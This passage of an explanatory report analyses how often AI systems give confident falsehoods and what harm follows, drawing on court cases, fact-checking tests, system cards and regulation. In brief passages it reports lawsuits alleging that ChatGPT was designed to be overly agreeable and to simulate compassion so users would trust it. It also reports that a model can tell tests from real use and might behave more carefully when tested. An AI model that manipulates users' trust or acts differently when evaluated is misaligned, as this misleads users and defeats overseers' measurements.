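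Some of the best records of confident falsehoods in real use come from courts, because judges explain their decisions in writing. Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by an AI system, usually citations to cases that do not exist. It also includes a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

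In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Because a model can also invent the text of a case it made up, a check is only useful if it relies on something other than the model.

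Every case in the database is an error that the user missed and someone else caught. The database leaves out errors that lawyers corrected before filing and errors that no court noticed, so we can't get f or c from it. It also doesn't show how many filings people prepared with AI. The quarterly counts for 2026 total 1,390 cases so far. If people had filed a million AI-assisted documents this year, that would be about one case per 700 documents, and if they had filed 100,000, about one per 70. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

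The number of cases also seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. There were 117 in the first 54 days of the fourth, a pace that would lead to about 200 for the full quarter. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. That is plausible, especially since use is growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

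But the counts for the most recent quarters may still grow, because Charlotin adds cases as he finds them. Lawyers may also have become more careful after seeing others fined, which would raise c rather than lower f. And some errors may have become harder to spot. In the HalluHard experiments, models with web search still often cited real sources for claims those sources did not support. A judge's clerk can find out in a minute that a case does not exist, but has to read a real case to see that it does not support the argument. A 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% even for specialized legal research tools that look up documents.

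### Falsehoods about other people

A lawyer who cites a case that a language model invented is usually the one fined. In other uses of these models, the person harmed takes no part in the conversation and has no chance to check the answer.

In January 2026, two publishers in Munich found that Google was answering searches about whether they were a scam with an AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes above the ordinary search results. One summary began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, unanswered calls and frequent changes of name. On 28 May, a regional court ordered Google to stop making most of these claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026). The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) explains that the model had mixed up the publishers with other companies and that none of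 the linked sources connected them, so the summary was unfaithful to its sources as well as false.

Google argued that users could follow the links and check, and that people generally know not to trust AI blindly. In the formula, this is a claim that c is high. The court rejected the argument, partly because the summary was understandable on its own and gave no sign that it might be unreliable, which brings it close to the definition of a confident falsehood. The Decoder adds that, according to studies, users almost never click on the sources in AI Overviews.

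Clicking the links might not help users much. The same article cites an analysis by the AI startup Oumi, which found that AI Overviews were right 91% of the time, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct answers. Users who checked the links would often be unable to confirm a true answer, so failing to confirm an answer would be weak evidence that it was false. At 91% accuracy, about 90,000 of every million overviews would be wrong.

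The publishers' attempts to get the summary corrected show how slow the process may be for a third party. They complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. They used the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

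The ruling is a preliminary injunction and is not final. Google plans to appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, contrasts the ruling with a decision four days later by a Berlin court, which declined to treat AI summaries as Google's own commercial statements. The Berlin case was about trademarks and unfair competition, so the two decisions don't directly contradict each other, but they differ on whether users take a summary to be Google's own words.

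Businesses that deploy someone else's model can be liable too. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) describes a 12 May ruling by a higher court in Hamm against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot had falsely told users that the clinic's two managing directors held the title of specialist in plastic and aesthetic surgery. This ruling is not final either.

### Everyday questions and medical advice

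For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions were ones the public might ask, ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. But some gave outdated figures as current, and several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

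Asking the same questions every day can reveal errors that a single test would miss, such as a question that a chatbot gets right on Monday and wrong on Sunday. But 22 questions are too few to estimate how often users get false answers, since each question makes up 4.5% of the test. The results are more useful for identifying what kinds of errors to look for. An out-of-date benefit rate is a serious error because it was once true and looks plausible to someone who needs the money.

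A single uncaught error can do the most harm in medical advice, but so far the court cases about it offer only allegations. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the states also accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it. If this is true, the design would make false answers more harmful without making them more frequent, because people who trust a chatbot are less likely to check its answers.

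OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for young users and would work with states on industry-wide rules. A private suit, reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, also accuses the company of practicing medicine without a license. No court has yet established these claims. Even if all of them were true, they would show how severe the harm can be, but not how often it happens.

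According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, the complaint Florida filed in June cites an international study from October 2025 in which about 45% of chatbots' answers about the news had errors or misrepresented the coverage. That figure is far too high to use as f because it includes problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attribution. The study found major inaccuracies in about 20% of answers.

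### What developers publish

A company estimating f before deployment will probably start with the developer's system card, which describes how the developer tested the model. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. The card also reports that the model's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. This distinction has had only modest effects on behavior so far, but if a model were more careful when it detected a test, its measured error rate would be lower than its error rate in real use.

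*Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes the tests in an earlier Anthropic card, for Claude Mythos Preview, including SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience, MASK, a multilingual test of facts, and questions with false premises. On the multilingual test, the model answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly and was unsure about 55.2%. Assessors need this kind of breakdown. The model handled 80.0% of the false-premise questions honestly, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made that test harder, so these scores can't be compared with those in older cards. The public tests listed here all use typed questions, so they don't measure errors with photographs.

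OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complain that the card gives "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions. The number matters because a difference in error rates is more likely to be due to chance on a smaller test. A fall in errors from 5% to 3% would mean four fewer wrong answers on a test with 200 questions and 200 fewer on a test with 10,000.

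Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, gave one overall score for the FACTS suite. That average doesn't show how much worse the model did on questions about images than on questions answered from memory. A company that wanted to let customers upload photographs would need the separate score for images.

None of these tests measures how many errors users catch or how much harm the uncaught errors do. Developers can't know this for every product that others build with their models, but they could report false, hedged and declined answers separately, for typed questions and for images, along with the number of questions.

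### What official frameworks ask for

NIST's profile for generative AI lists confabulation as one of 12 risks. Its suggested actions include checking the sources and citations in a system's output, before release and during use, and not generalizing about performance from narrow or anecdotal tests. It also warns that people may rely too heavily on AI systems. The profile is voluntary. It doesn't set an acceptable error rate, which makes sense because the harm from an error varies so much between uses.

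The European Union's AI Act makes accuracy a legal duty only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" for their purpose and to perform consistently over their lifetime. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires providers to design the systems so that people can oversee them and are aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

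Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended use, regardless of how often it is wrong. The category covers AI that helps judges research the law, for example, but generally not a chatbot that a lawyer uses to write a brief. Most of the errors in Charlotin's database would therefore fall outside Article 15. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, such as documenting how they evaluated a model, but they don't have to reach any particular level of accuracy.

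The Act originally required the high-risk duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and the courts, and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Under the proposed dates, the accuracy duties do not yet apply.

Neither framework counts training on images in a model's favor. Doing so would fit poorly with the Act's approach, since a hiring tool has to be accurate enough for hiring regardless of how its developer trained it.

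### Whether image training justifies a lower rating

For typed questions, there is only weak evidence that image training lowers f in the formula. That makes it a weak reason to give a multimodal model a lower risk rating, even though the model has learned about the world from more than words. Real pictures made no clear difference to trivia scores in Wu and colleagues' experiments, and leading models that all accept images differ enormously in how readily they guess.

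Accepting images also adds a new source of errors. Suppose the company in the invented example lets its chatbot's users upload photographs, and users ask 20,000 additional questions a day about those photographs. If 15% of the answers are false and the other factors stay the same, the photographs add 24 harms a day to the original 40. To offset the added harms, the share of false answers to typed questions would have to fall from 5% to 2%.

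But photographs may also replace less accurate typed descriptions. Someone who photographs a medicine label can't mistype the dose. Suppose users would otherwise have described the same 20,000 things in words, and 25% of the answers would have been false because the descriptions were poor. Those questions would have caused 40 harms a day, and photographs would reduce this to 24. This is a good reason to accept images in some products, but the benefit comes from better input, not from image training making a model more truthful. A company can only find out whether photographs reduce harm by testing both kinds of input with its own users.

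To justify a lower risk rating for typed questions, a developer would need a matched comparison of models trained with and without images. Wu and colleagues made such a comparison, but the developer's would need to use fully trained models and questions from the intended use, and to count abstentions separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in false answers from 5% to 4%, the developer would need about 6,700 questions for each model, or somewhat fewer if both models answered the same ones. Training each version more than once would also help, since scores vary between training runs.

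Questions about images need separate tests, because a model that recalls facts well can still misread a picture. A test for a medical product should include blurred photographs, questions about things not in the picture, and failed uploads, since models have described X-rays that nobody sent them. Testers should also ask some questions with the images removed, to check that a high score depends on the images.

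A risk assessment should also cover fake images, because people now ask chatbots about pictures they have seen online. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several chatbots had given it misinformation about false claims and fake content, including AI-generated images. Some did so even after the charity had published its own articles on the subject, so having a correct answer online did not guarantee that a chatbot would give it.

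### When fewer errors lead to less checking

Better models could also change how users behave. Checking is clearly worthwhile when a chatbot is wrong once in 10 answers, but if it is wrong once in 1,000, most people will stop checking and miss the error.

Dell'Acqua (2022) found something similar in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with the help of AI recommendations. Recruiters who received higher-quality recommendations put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those who received lower-quality ones. The AI recommended candidates and did not answer questions in conversation, so the effect may be larger or smaller with chatbots. Florida's lawsuit makes a broader claim about ChatGPT, alleging that users "have lost critical thinking skills" (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

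Less checking can cancel out the benefit of a better model only if users were catching many errors before the model improved. In the original example, users caught only 20% of false answers. If the model then made half as many errors and users stopped checking completely, harms would still fall from 40 a day to 25. But suppose the users are pharmacists who catch 90% of errors. If the model makes half as many errors and the pharmacists now catch only 70% of them, harms rise from 5 a day to 7.5. In general, less checking can outweigh a halving of errors only if users were previously catching more than half of them. The worry therefore applies much more to professionals whose checking makes the product safe than to casual users who rarely checked anything.

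More accurate models may also attract more users and more serious questions, which would raise N and h. A lawyer who used a chatbot in 2023 to improve the wording of a letter may now use one to find precedents.

An employer could keep people alert by inserting known errors into the output. Recording how many they catch would also measure c. Developers could help by showing users when an answer is doubtful. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with the help of an AI search engine. When the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers than when it expressed none. Hedging helps only if the model does it more when it is wrong than when it is right. A general notice that AI can make mistakes appears next to true and false answers alike, so users can't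 use it to decide which ones to check.
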